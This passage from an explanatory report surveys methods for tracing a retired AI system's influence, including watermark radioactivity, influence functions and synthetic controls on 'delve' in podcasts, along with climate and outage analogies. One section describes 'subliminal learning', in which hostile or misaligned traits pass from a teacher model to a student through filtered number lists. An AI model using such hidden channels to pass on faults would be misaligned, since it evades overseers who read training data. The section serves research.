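| The exact text the student learned from | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% watermarked | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% watermarked |
| Other watermarked text from the teacher | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% watermarked | p below 10⁻⁵ needs about 10% watermarked |

A small p-value in this test is evidence that the student was trained on the teacher's watermarked text, but it does not measure the teacher's share of the training data. A student with 1% watermarked data can produce a far smaller p-value than one with 5% if the investigator has better text to test it with.

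The trace is also weaker when the watermark's green list depends on more preceding tokens. In a separate experiment with fully watermarked training text, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four. Further training weakens the trace too. For a student whose original training data was 10% watermarked, a second round of training on text by people raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

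All of these students were fine-tuned, which is a short additional stage of training on a small dataset, and in the main experiment they trained on the same text three times. Influence would be much harder to trace in a model trained only once on a few of System A's procedures, among trillions of tokens from the web.

Once System A has stopped, an investigator needs a stock of watermarked text, the key, and the rule for splitting text into tokens. System A can no longer produce more of this text, but another model with the same key could. If the investigator used that model's text, a positive result would not show which of the two models the student had learned from.

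### A watermark in the model's weights

Sander and colleagues' method requires access to the student, but *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, August 2026) presents a design that requires only some of the student's text. The work used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a component called a router activates only a few of them.

A secret seed selects three experts and a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. Extra training then makes those three experts favour green tokens. To test a text, the developer runs it through a stored copy of the watermarked model to find the positions where the three experts would have been active, then counts the green tokens that follow. The developer compares this count with what a stored copy without the watermark would have produced.

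To see whether the watermark passes to a student, te Lintelo and colleagues had two watermarked teachers continue 40,000 web passages, then trained an ordinary Llama model on each teacher's continuations. The Llama models have no experts, so any preference for green tokens had to come from the text. The detector flagged 79.2% of one student's texts and 81.1% of the other's, but only 1.4% and 1.3% of texts by control students, whose teachers had no watermark.

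An investigator with 20 texts from a suspect model could therefore expect about 16 flags if the model was such a student, and probably none if it was not. But the extra training of the students in this experiment used only the teacher's text, not a mixture with other data. Detection also fell when a different model paraphrased the teachers' own texts, from 95.3% to 34.9% for one teacher and from 91.6% to 57.0% for the other.

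The developer has to store two complete copies of the retired model, one with the watermark and one without, and be able to run both. System A could have stopped serving customers years earlier, but its weights would still have to exist.

### Evidence from the order of training

Some models have no watermark but do have good training records. For these, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the tendency of language models to memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

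Developers usually shuffle their training data at random. If a suspect model gives higher probabilities to examples that came late in System A's training, it probably derives from System A, because an independent model's probabilities would be unrelated to that random order. The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had made by fine-tuning open models, and obtained p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

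The method can also correct a faulty record. The documentation for a model that researchers often use to study training listed a training dataset without duplicates. The test strongly indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that the model's developers had used the version with duplicates.

All of these suspect models contained the original model's weights, modified by further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test models trained only on another model's outputs. The method could probably show that System A's developer built a successor by training System A further, but it may not detect a model that an outsider trained only on System A's outputs.

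### Tracing single sentences

If an investigator already knows who the teacher was, it may be possible to trace particular sentences. In December 2025, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, studied students that had learned from another model's written reasoning. They ran each student's answers through three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. For every sentence, they calculated the typical probability per token under each model:

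**sentence probability = exp(average of log p over the sentence's tokens)**

They then sorted the sentences into four groups. Suppose the threshold for a meaningful difference is 0.1. A sentence with a probability of 0.8 under the teacher and 0.3 under the original student is a teacher sentence. If the figures are reversed, it is a student sentence. If they are 0.45 and 0.40, but the probability under the distilled student is 0.8, it is a boosted sentence. Sentences with nearly the same probability under all three models are shared.

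When three openly available student models answered mathematics and science questions, on average more than 70% of the sentences in their answers were teacher or boosted sentences. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the models analyse the question and plan.

A boosted sentence belongs in an estimate of the difference distillation made, even though it does not come distinctively from the teacher, because distillation made it more likely (twice as likely in the example above). A teacher sentence might be just as likely under a rival model that reasons in a similar way. The method assumes, but cannot prove, that the investigator has identified the right teacher.

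The four methods need very different things to have survived:

| Method | Access to the later model | What someone must have kept from the stopped system |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity test | Token probabilities, or roughly 10,000 written answers | Watermark key, token rules and a stock of watermarked text |
| Watermark in experts | About 300 tokens of its text for each test | Weights with and without the watermark, and the secret seed |
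| Training-order test | Probabilities for chosen passages, or answers from which to estimate them | Training examples and their order |
| Sentence tracing | Its weights, before and after distillation | Weights that can still run |

A developer that deletes a retired model together with its keys and records makes all four impossible.

### Estimating the difference

Training-data attribution estimates how a model would differ if some of its training data had been absent. The standard definition of an example's effect relies on leave-one-out retraining:

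**effect of an example = result with all the data − result after retraining without that example**

The developer could measure the probability that the newer model opens a draft with a list of exceptions. To find System A's effect on that probability, the developer would remove all of System A's outputs from the training data together and train the model again.

Retraining a large model even once is expensive, and chance makes the retrained model hard to compare with the original. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) explains that two training runs on the same data can produce different models because the starting values and the order of the data vary. An investigator can average over many runs to learn how data of this kind usually affects a model. To learn how one particular model would have differed without it, the investigator must keep the starting values and data order fixed, which requires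 detailed records from the model's developer.

Influence functions avoid retraining. Every training example starts with a weight of 1. The method calculates how fast the result would change if that weight changed slightly, and assumes that the same rate holds all the way down to zero. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give the usual formula for the influence of a training example *z* on a query *x*:

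**influence = g(x)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)**

Here g(z) is the gradient for the training example, a list of how much the model's error on *z* would change with a small change in each parameter. g(x) is the same list for the query, *x*. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the total training error curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can change without raising the training error much. A large positive score means that giving *z* more weight in training would reduce the model's error on *x*.

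Adding up the scores for all of System A's procedures gives an estimate of their joint effect. This fails when the effect is overdetermined, for example when either of two procedures would have been enough to teach the newer model a rule. Slightly reducing the weight of one changes almost nothing, so both scores and their sum are close to zero. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists this problem among the limitations of influence functions, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant training data lowers the performance of attribution methods.

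### How well the estimates predict retraining

The usual check is to remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model each time and compare the results with the method's predictions. A rank correlation of 1 means the method put all the removals in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

MAGIC calculates the influence exactly by working back through every step of training. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the data for a small image classifier, MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the retrained models' errors, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97 on instruction data, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

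This is a major improvement, but MAGIC requires a lot of computation when an investigator wants to examine many outputs separately. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes this problem and proposes approximations that require less. Removing random subsets is also an easier test than removing System A's procedures would be. Those procedures resemble one another, so removing them all could deprive the model of a whole style, and a straight-line estimate may be less accurate for such a change.

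Methods that need less computation work on much larger models. Li and colleagues compressed the gradients, which took up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method, and applied their method to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. They checked its predictions against retraining for only a far smaller model. For the largest model, they used a test that needs less computation and checks whether a little extra training on the highest-scoring examples makes the output in question more likely.

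Other recent studies suggest that such methods are better at finding relevant examples than at measuring effects:

- Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small language models on controlled data. The examples with high scores were relevant on average, but did not always have the property under study, and the results varied with the setting.
- *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* trained 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. It cautions that this validation does not mean the scores predict how large the effect of a removal will be.
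- *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. Removing the ten highest-scoring examples for each subject and retraining made the model repeat the false facts less often, and attribution methods did better than simpler ways of choosing examples.

A ranking can help an auditor find which of System A's procedures the newer model learned a mistake from. But a counterfactual share requires the size of the effect, and so far the evidence that the sizes are accurate comes mainly from exact calculations on fairly small models.

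### Removing a whole stage of training

A developer often uses a teacher's outputs in one separate stage, after the model has learned from general text. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the effect of such a stage as a unit:

**stage effect = performance of the actual model − performance if the stage's updates had not happened**

Their estimator calculates how each update changed the model's parameters, carries that change forward through the later updates and adds up the results. They compared the estimates with models that they actually retrained without each stage. The correlations over test examples were:

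| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues' mathematical limit on the error grows with the number of updates after a stage begins, so late stages are generally easier to assess. This makes the method better suited to distillation, which often comes late. But the method needs a log of the updates and the training settings, and Zhang and colleagues say it is still an open question whether it works for large models.

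The estimator also works less well when the relevant examples are spread out. In one test with deliberately corrupted training images, it had more trouble identifying the affected batches when every batch contained some. If System A's procedures reached the newer model through a general collection of web pages, there would be no separate stage to remove. For image generators, *GUDA* instead briefly trains the finished model further to approximate a model trained without a chosen group of images.

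Removing the training stage that used System A's text shows only how the model would behave with less training. If System A had never been available, the developer would probably have bought a rival's outputs instead. In the agency's example, the model might open 10% of its drafts with a list of exceptions if the text is removed without a substitute, and 34% if a rival's text replaces it. The first comparison would attribute 75% of the habit to System A, and the second 15%. To estimate the second share, someone has to choose the replacement text and train a model on it.

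### Images with no traceable source

Sometimes removing any one source from the training data changes almost nothing in a model's output. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied image generators using a diffusion ensemble, which averages the predictions of several components, each trained separately on a different part of the data. They removed an image by switching off every component whose training data included it, which avoided both retraining and approximation.

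The difficulty is removing one image without losing any others. Suppose there are four components and each image goes to two of them. Six images can each have a different pair: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, or 3 and 4. Switching off components 1 and 2 removes the first image completely, but every other image remains in component 3 or 4. The number of combinations grows quickly, so twelve components would in principle be enough for 924 images or artists if each went to six of them.

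Dai and Gifford removed one source at a time and measured the largest change that any removal made to each generated picture. They tested 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. The largest change was smaller in ensembles trained on more images, whether they compared pixels or content. The pattern also held when they removed all photographs of one person or all works by one artist. It was not a side effect of the ensembles, because it also appeared when they retrained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on small datasets.

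Resemblance can be a misleading sign of influence. The training image closest to one generated picture was an eighteenth-century landscape by Thomas Jones, but when Dai and Gifford removed all of Jones's work, the model still produced largely the same picture.

Dai and Gifford conjecture that redundancy explains the result. If many paintings contain the same kind of light, trees and composition, a model can still learn these features when one painter's work is missing. They note that removing duplicates from the data might make outputs easier to attribute. They also expect the same decline in other kinds of model, since the redundancy is in the data. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), whether it occurs in large language models is still an open question.

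In that article, Dai argues that if removing data leaves the output unchanged, then "that piece of data didn't affect the output". This is the but-for test, which is weak when causes can replace one another. The result is strong evidence that no single source made a difference, but it isn't evidence that the sources contributed nothing together. Dai and Gifford state that their findings leave room for attribution to larger groups.

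A stopped system's outputs can be such a group. In one experiment, Dai and Gifford randomly divided handwritten digits into 96 groups of about 1% each, and the effect of removing a group still shrank as the dataset grew. But a random group resembles the remaining data, while System A's drafts may have a style that no other source shares. The effect of removing them would depend largely on how many other texts the newer model could have learned the same things from.

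### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Searching the training data for text that resembles the student's behaviour can also miss influence. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The original model named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, and the student did so about 60% of the time. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

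Teacher models passed on harmful traits in the same way. One had become hostile after training on insecure computer code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated, but about 10% of its student's answers to ordinary questions were still harmful or hostile.

The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. A student based on Alibaba's Qwen did not pick up the trait from numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher. The paper's mathematical result helps explain why. If the two models start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. This is not guaranteed when the starting parameters differ.

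A developer that builds a successor on System A's base model could therefore pass on one of System A's faults by training the successor on outputs that seem unrelated to the fault. The developer would find the effect by retraining without those outputs, but not by reading them.

### The dispute over Chinese models

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

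Some of the public evidence comes from account records. In February, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked the accounts to the companies using evidence such as IP addresses and request metadata. If Anthropic identified the companies correctly, they collected a great deal of Claude's output, but the count does not measure how much of it they trained on or how much worse their models would be without it.

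People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason those models have narrowed the gap with American ones (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July.

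The two sides may disagree partly because they have different information. American companies have records of the queries, while Chinese developers know what else went into their models. Each side also benefits from its own answer, since a large effect supports the case for American restrictions and a small one gives Chinese engineers more credit.

The two accounts may also be compatible, since distillation could be a main reason for a developer's progress without being the only one. Computing power matters too. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If a developer needs both good training data and enough chips, removing either could undo most of its progress.

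It is also unclear what a Chinese company would have used without access to Claude. It could have learned from another American model, a Chinese competitor's open model or answers that it paid people to write. Neither side has said publicly which alternative it assumes. A radioactivity test would be relatively easy on models with public weights, but only if the companies collected watermarked text, and Anthropic's count predates the EU's labelling duty by several months. Even a positive result would show only that a model had been exposed to the text. To measure the difference that exposure made, a developer would have to retrain one of its models with a realistic substitute for the American outputs, and only the Chinese companies have the records to do that.

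## Estimating the world without the system from data

A developer with complete records can retrain a model without a stopped system's outputs, but researchers who study the system's effect on people cannot rerun the history of a language or a profession. They have to estimate what would have happened without it. They can compare against things the system did not affect, simulate the alternative with a model, or observe what changes when a system suddenly becomes unavailable.

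### Building a comparison from unaffected series

A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unaffected series, used to estimate what the affected series would have been without the system. Suppose an agency had 700 procedures just before it adopted System A, while P and Q, two similar agencies that never used it, had 500 and 1,000. A mix of 60% P and 40% Q gives 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,000, or 700. If the same mix also matches the agency's numbers in each of the previous ten years, it is a reasonable guide to what would have happened without System A. Today P has 550 procedures and Q has 1,050, so the mix gives 750. If the agency actually has 1,000, the estimated counterfactual share is 250 out of 1,000, or 25%.

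The choice of P and Q also determines which world the mix estimates. If neither agency used any AI, the mix estimates a world with no comparable AI. If both bought a rival's model, it estimates a world in which the rival's model replaced the system. If only one of them used AI, the mix estimates neither world.

### How "delve" entered speech

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues used synthetic controls to estimate how ChatGPT changed the words people say (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024). Their enlarged 2026 version of the study follows podcasts up to April of that year.

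The researchers chose speech because if "delve" appears in an article, the writer may have picked up the word from ChatGPT, or ChatGPT may have written the sentence. In an unscripted conversation, the speaker has to supply the word. The researchers collected about 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes and kept those in which at least two people took turns talking. They trained a classifier to recognise unscripted speech, using human ratings based on hesitations, repetitions and similar slips. These filters left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation.

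To find words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, researchers had OpenAI's models revise texts that people had written before its release, then compared the vocabulary of the originals and the revisions. "Delve" ranked first. When GPT-3.5 revised scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold.

The outcome variable is the fraction of each month's episodes that contain the word at least once. For "delve", they built the comparison in five steps:

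1. They excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning, since people who start saying "delve" may say its synonyms less.
2. From the remaining words, they kept the half that ChatGPT's revisions had changed least in frequency.
3. They picked the 100 of these whose use had followed the most similar course over the six years before ChatGPT's release.
4. They chose weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, so that the mix tracked "delve" as closely as possible over those six years.
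5. They continued the mix past the release date and compared it with the actual use of "delve".

Five of the 100 words, "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars", make up 82% of the mix, and most of the others received almost no weight. The five have little to do with delving, which is intended because ChatGPT would probably have influenced the use of words with similar meanings too. The method needs words that people used about as often as "delve", with similar changes over time.

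Between 13 and 18 months after the release, science and technology podcasts used "delve" 44% more often than the synthetic control. By the winter of 2025–26, they used it 15% less often. The table gives the gap for each type of podcast, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
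| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| Sample across all categories | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

A 44% rise above the comparison world gives a counterfactual share of 0.44 / 1.44, or about 31% (confidence interval 18% to 39%). Roughly three in ten of the science and technology episodes that contained "delve" in those months would not have contained it without ChatGPT.

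Yakura and colleagues checked whether chance could easily produce such a gap by repeating the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured it. None departed from its own synthetic control as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how well the control had fitted before the release. This gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 comparison words.

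Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly. "Delve" rose and then fell back, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high.

### Rival explanations for the rise

A change that begins when ChatGPT appears could still have another cause. When Yakura and colleagues looked at all 3,535 words in their data, whether or not ChatGPT favors them, they found changes that ChatGPT's word preferences did not cause. The words "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus" fell most steeply, while technical words such as "gpu" and "python" rose as people talked more about machine learning.

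The best evidence against a general drift in vocabulary is that the change was larger for words ChatGPT prefers more strongly. The 1% of words with the highest preference scores sped up by an average of about 7% a year relative to their controls, compared with about 1% for the whole vocabulary. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the words at random, the average for the top 1% rarely reached 3%. Excluding "delve" hardly changes the result.

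The researchers also tested whether people had already started to favour these words and ChatGPT had learned the trend from them, in which case the rise should have begun before the release. They moved the assumed starting date through 28 earlier months, and the average change was close to zero each time. It increased only when the period under study included the actual launch.

Some more mundane explanations also fail. Mentions of Taylor Swift could have inflated the count for "swift", so the researchers had a language model check the sense in which speakers used each word. The rise in "delve" was about the same without the ten shows where it was said most often. Some scripted speech probably remains in the data, because the classifier that detects unscripted episodes is only about 90% accurate.

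The comparison words are harder to defend. If ChatGPT also changed how often people use those words, the mix no longer represents a world without it. Yakura and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but reply that the gap would still show that people took up words ChatGPT overuses more than words it uses at a normal rate. This is a good defence of the claim that ChatGPT influenced speech, but a weaker one of the exact figure of 44%.

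### A randomised test

The podcasts show what happened to a population, but not whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 496 people. In a guessing game, a chatbot described a picture and each participant had to find it among six. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" rather than "cup" or "repair" rather than "fix", and they randomly assigned which word each participant would read.

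After each round, participants described the picture aloud. They used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

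Random assignment rules out the possibility that the chatbot was following an existing trend. But the test came minutes after the game, so it can't show whether the effect lasts for months. The words were also ordinary synonyms, which people may adopt more readily than a conspicuous word like "delve". The experiment supports the mechanism behind the podcast result but doesn't confirm the size of that result.

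### Why one model could leave a measurable trace

Like GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT has run on several models, but its free version ran on GPT-3.5 for about 18 months. During that time, millions of people used the same model with the same unusual preferences. GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 as the free default on May 30, 2024.

The link to GPT-3.5 is still weaker than the link to ChatGPT. Some customers were using GPT-4 during the same months, and the researchers calculated preference scores from three OpenAI models together. The synthetic control also estimates a world in which OpenAI never released ChatGPT, not one in which it released ChatGPT with a different model, which might have used "delve" just as often.

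After May 2024, the evidence became much harder to interpret because people divided their time among more models and providers, and the models changed. Revision by GPT-4o raised the odds of "delve" appearing in a scientific abstract about 40-fold, down from 380-fold. Revision by GPT-5, from August 2025, reduced the odds to about 0.7 times the human level, and GPT-5 no longer overused most of the other signature words.

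The words whose use stayed high are therefore especially relevant to a stopped system. If people still say "meticulous" more often in 2026, when the latest OpenAI models no longer overuse it, the habit may be left over from GPT-3.5. But speakers may also have been hearing the word from GPT-4o until 2025, from another company's model, or from each other. A synthetic control can estimate how far the word's use is above its expected level, but it can't identify which of these sources keeps it there.

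### When the effect turns negative

If people say "delve" 15% less often than in its synthetic control, the formula for the counterfactual share gives (0.85 − 1) / 0.85, or about −18%. As with other negative shares, it is clearer to report the 15% difference itself.

The science and technology figure is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero. The 35% fall across all categories is better supported, with a p-value of 0.05. That sample had shown no clear rise before the fall, so some of the people who now avoid "delve" may never have adopted it.

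Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once newspapers and social media had made it a sign of AI writing. The change in the models could also explain the decline, which began around the time GPT-4o became free. But if people had only stopped picking up the word from ChatGPT, its use should have drifted back to the old level, not below it. Imitation of GPT-5, which uses "delve" slightly less than people do, is unlikely to explain the further drop, because the words that earlier models avoided did not become rarer in speech. Avoidance therefore seems the better explanation, although the study did not measure how many speakers knew about the word's reputation.

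Public awareness could also have inflated the earlier rise, if podcasters said "delve" while joking about ChatGPT. But this cannot explain the whole pattern, because the other words ChatGPT favours rose even when the researchers excluded "delve" from the analysis.

On this account, ChatGPT is responsible for both the rise and the fall. At some point between them, the word's frequency must have returned to its expected level, making the counterfactual share zero. Some people were then saying "delve" because of ChatGPT, and others were avoiding it for the same reason. The zero would correctly describe the word's frequency, but it would be wrong to conclude that ChatGPT no longer affected the word.

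### Removing one producer from the climate

Climate scientists can simulate a comparison world instead of assembling one from unaffected data series, which is useful when every part of the world is affected. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025), Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues calculated how much 180 fossil fuel and cement producers had warmed the planet. The producers include states as well as companies such as ExxonMobil. The largest is the Soviet Union, which has emitted nothing since it dissolved in 1991.

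The researchers began with a ledger of each producer's carbon dioxide and methane from 1854 to 2023, estimated from production records. It includes the emissions from customers who burned the fuel. They ran a simplified climate model with everyone's emissions, then ran it again for each producer with only that producer's emissions removed:

**contribution = warming with all emissions − warming without that producer's emissions**

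They repeated the simulations 2,400 times with different assumptions about the climate and gave more weight to the versions that best matched measurements. By 2023, the world was about 1.30 °C warmer than in 1850–1900. The 180 producers accounted for 0.67 °C of this, or 52%, and the 14 largest for 0.33 °C.

The ledger covers only about 75% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, so the producers' true contribution is probably larger. But burning fossil fuels also releases particles that cool the climate. Including these particles would reduce the fossil fuel sector's contribution by about 10%, though the researchers could not divide their effect among companies.

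The age of the emissions also matters. Land and sea gradually absorb some of the carbon dioxide, so an old tonne adds less to today's concentration than a recent one. But the old tonne also warmed the planet in the meantime and used up some of the capacity of land and sea to absorb more. The model includes both effects, so researchers can still calculate the Soviet Union's share of the warming more than thirty years after it ended.

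### From warming to heatwaves

Quilcaille and colleagues then estimated how much each producer had contributed to individual heatwaves. They started with 226 that a disaster database had recorded between 2000 and 2023. For each one, they did the following:

1. They calculated the average temperature over the same region and days of the year in every year on record.
2. They fitted a probability curve for extreme values, which shifts as the global temperature rises.
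3. They used the curve to find the probability of a heatwave at least that hot, given the actual global temperature and given that of 1850–1900.
4. They recalculated the probability with each producer's warming removed.

Checks on the statistics eliminated 13 of the heatwaves. Climate change had made all of the other 213 hotter and more likely. It made the 2021 heatwave in the American Pacific Northwest an estimated 3.1 °C hotter and more than 10,000 times more likely, though the lower limit for the increase in likelihood was only seven times.

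Warming raises the probability of extreme heat faster and faster, so a producer's effect depends on how much the others have already emitted. The researchers therefore calculated each producer's leave-one-out effect, which they call "all-but-one", and its first-in effect, which they call "add-one-to-none". Their estimate is the average:

**contribution to probability = (all-but-one + add-one-to-none) / 2**

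This method would give the Shapley share if there were two contributors, but with 180 it leaves out every order in which a producer joins neither first nor last. The researchers checked that the contributions added up to roughly the total probability, and excluded the one heatwave for which they did not.

An invented heatwave shows how to read the results. Suppose its yearly probability is:

| Whose warming is present | Probability |
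|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.001% |
| Producer P's only | 0.002% |
| Everyone's except P's | 9% |
| Everyone's | 10% |

P's all-but-one effect is 1 percentage point and its add-one-to-none effect is 0.001 points, so the average is about 0.5 points. To express the average as a multiple, Quilcaille and colleagues divide it by the original probability and add 1. The result is about 500, even though P's emissions alone would only have doubled the probability.

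The study finds that the Soviet Union's emissions made 53 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, and that even those of the smallest producer, Elgaugol, did this for 16. The researchers' conclusion that each producer's emissions alone would have made those heatwaves possible is stronger than their formula supports, because half of the formula measures what a producer adds on top of everyone else's warming. The contributions in degrees are easier to interpret. For the 14 largest producers, the typical contribution to a heatwave's temperature was between 0.01 °C and 0.09 °C.

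*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) extends this kind of calculation to economic losses from extreme heat. The main objection to both studies is that they remove a producer's emissions and assume no one else would have sold the fuel. If Chevron had never existed, its customers would have bought much of their oil elsewhere. The Soviet case is even clearer, since another government would have ruled the same coalfields and probably mined them. The 0.67 °C is therefore the effect of the emissions, not of the producers' existence.

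### What the climate calculation has that AI lacks

The climate calculation depends on three things that are mostly unavailable for a stopped AI system:

| What it needs | Fossil fuel producers | A stopped AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A ledger of what each source released | Production records going back to 1854 | Usage logs, if the operator kept them |
| Units with the same effect whoever released them | Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere | One draft that everyone copies can outweigh a thousand that nobody reads |
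| A tested model of the response | Simulations that researchers can check against measured temperatures | No comparable model of how an office or a language responds |

Better logs would solve only the first problem. With a complete record of GPT-3.5's conversations, we could count how often it wrote "delve". We would still need to know how many repetitions it takes before someone adopts the word, how many friends that person passes it on to, and when people start to find it embarrassing. The last question has no equivalent for carbon dioxide, whose warming effect doesn't depend on press coverage.

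A narrower outcome, such as an agency's procedures, could be easier to estimate. An investigator could survey how often staff copy a draft and how long they keep it, then simulate the rulebook without System A. The simulation would be only as accurate as those rates, and the investigator would have to test them on other agencies before relying on them.

### Outages

Researchers can sometimes observe what happens when a system stops. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who lost access to language models, recalls an argument by the scholar Star that people often see how much they rely on a technology only when it breaks down.

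Financial markets record every trade to the second, so trading data can show the effects of even a short outage. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. The fall was larger for companies with news just before or during the outage, which is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to interpret the news. He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, compared five-minute intervals and found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower while ChatGPT was down. A placebo test showed no significant effect.

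An outage is a good experiment because its timing is usually unrelated to the outcome. The experiment fails when something else breaks at the same time. In November 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare took down ChatGPT along with many other services, so the loss of any of them could have caused a drop in work that day. People may also postpone a task for an hour, and a researcher who stops measuring work when the service returns will mistake the delay for a loss.

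### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A ban lasts longer. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban about four weeks later. Researchers compared Italy with countries that had no ban, using a method called difference-in-differences:

**effect = (Italy during the ban − Italy before) − (other countries during the ban − other countries before)**

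Subtracting the change in other countries removes anything that affected Italy and those countries equally, such as a new version of a programming tool. The method assumes that Italy would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Three studies measured outcomes using data from GitHub, a site where people store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported within weeks that Italian developers' output had fallen by about half for two business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a very different result. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for the whole ban and the four weeks after it.

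| Study | Developers | Period of the ban | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | First two business days | About 50% fewer software releases, then recovery |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | First four working days | No systematic change in experienced developers' overall output; less experienced ones about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days |
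| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | All four weeks | Productivity down 6.4%, use of new programming languages down 8.4% |

The halving in the 2023 paper was in formal software releases, which only 2.4% of the developers made on a typical day, and it appeared only among those who listed an employer or other organisation. Those developers' total activity did not change significantly. The case illustrates the risk of choosing the outcome variable after looking at several.

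The later two studies can both be right about developers overall. Losing ChatGPT may matter little over four days to someone in the middle of a long project, but more over a month. The findings on beginners are harder to reconcile. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer spent time on its mistakes. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most productivity from having it.

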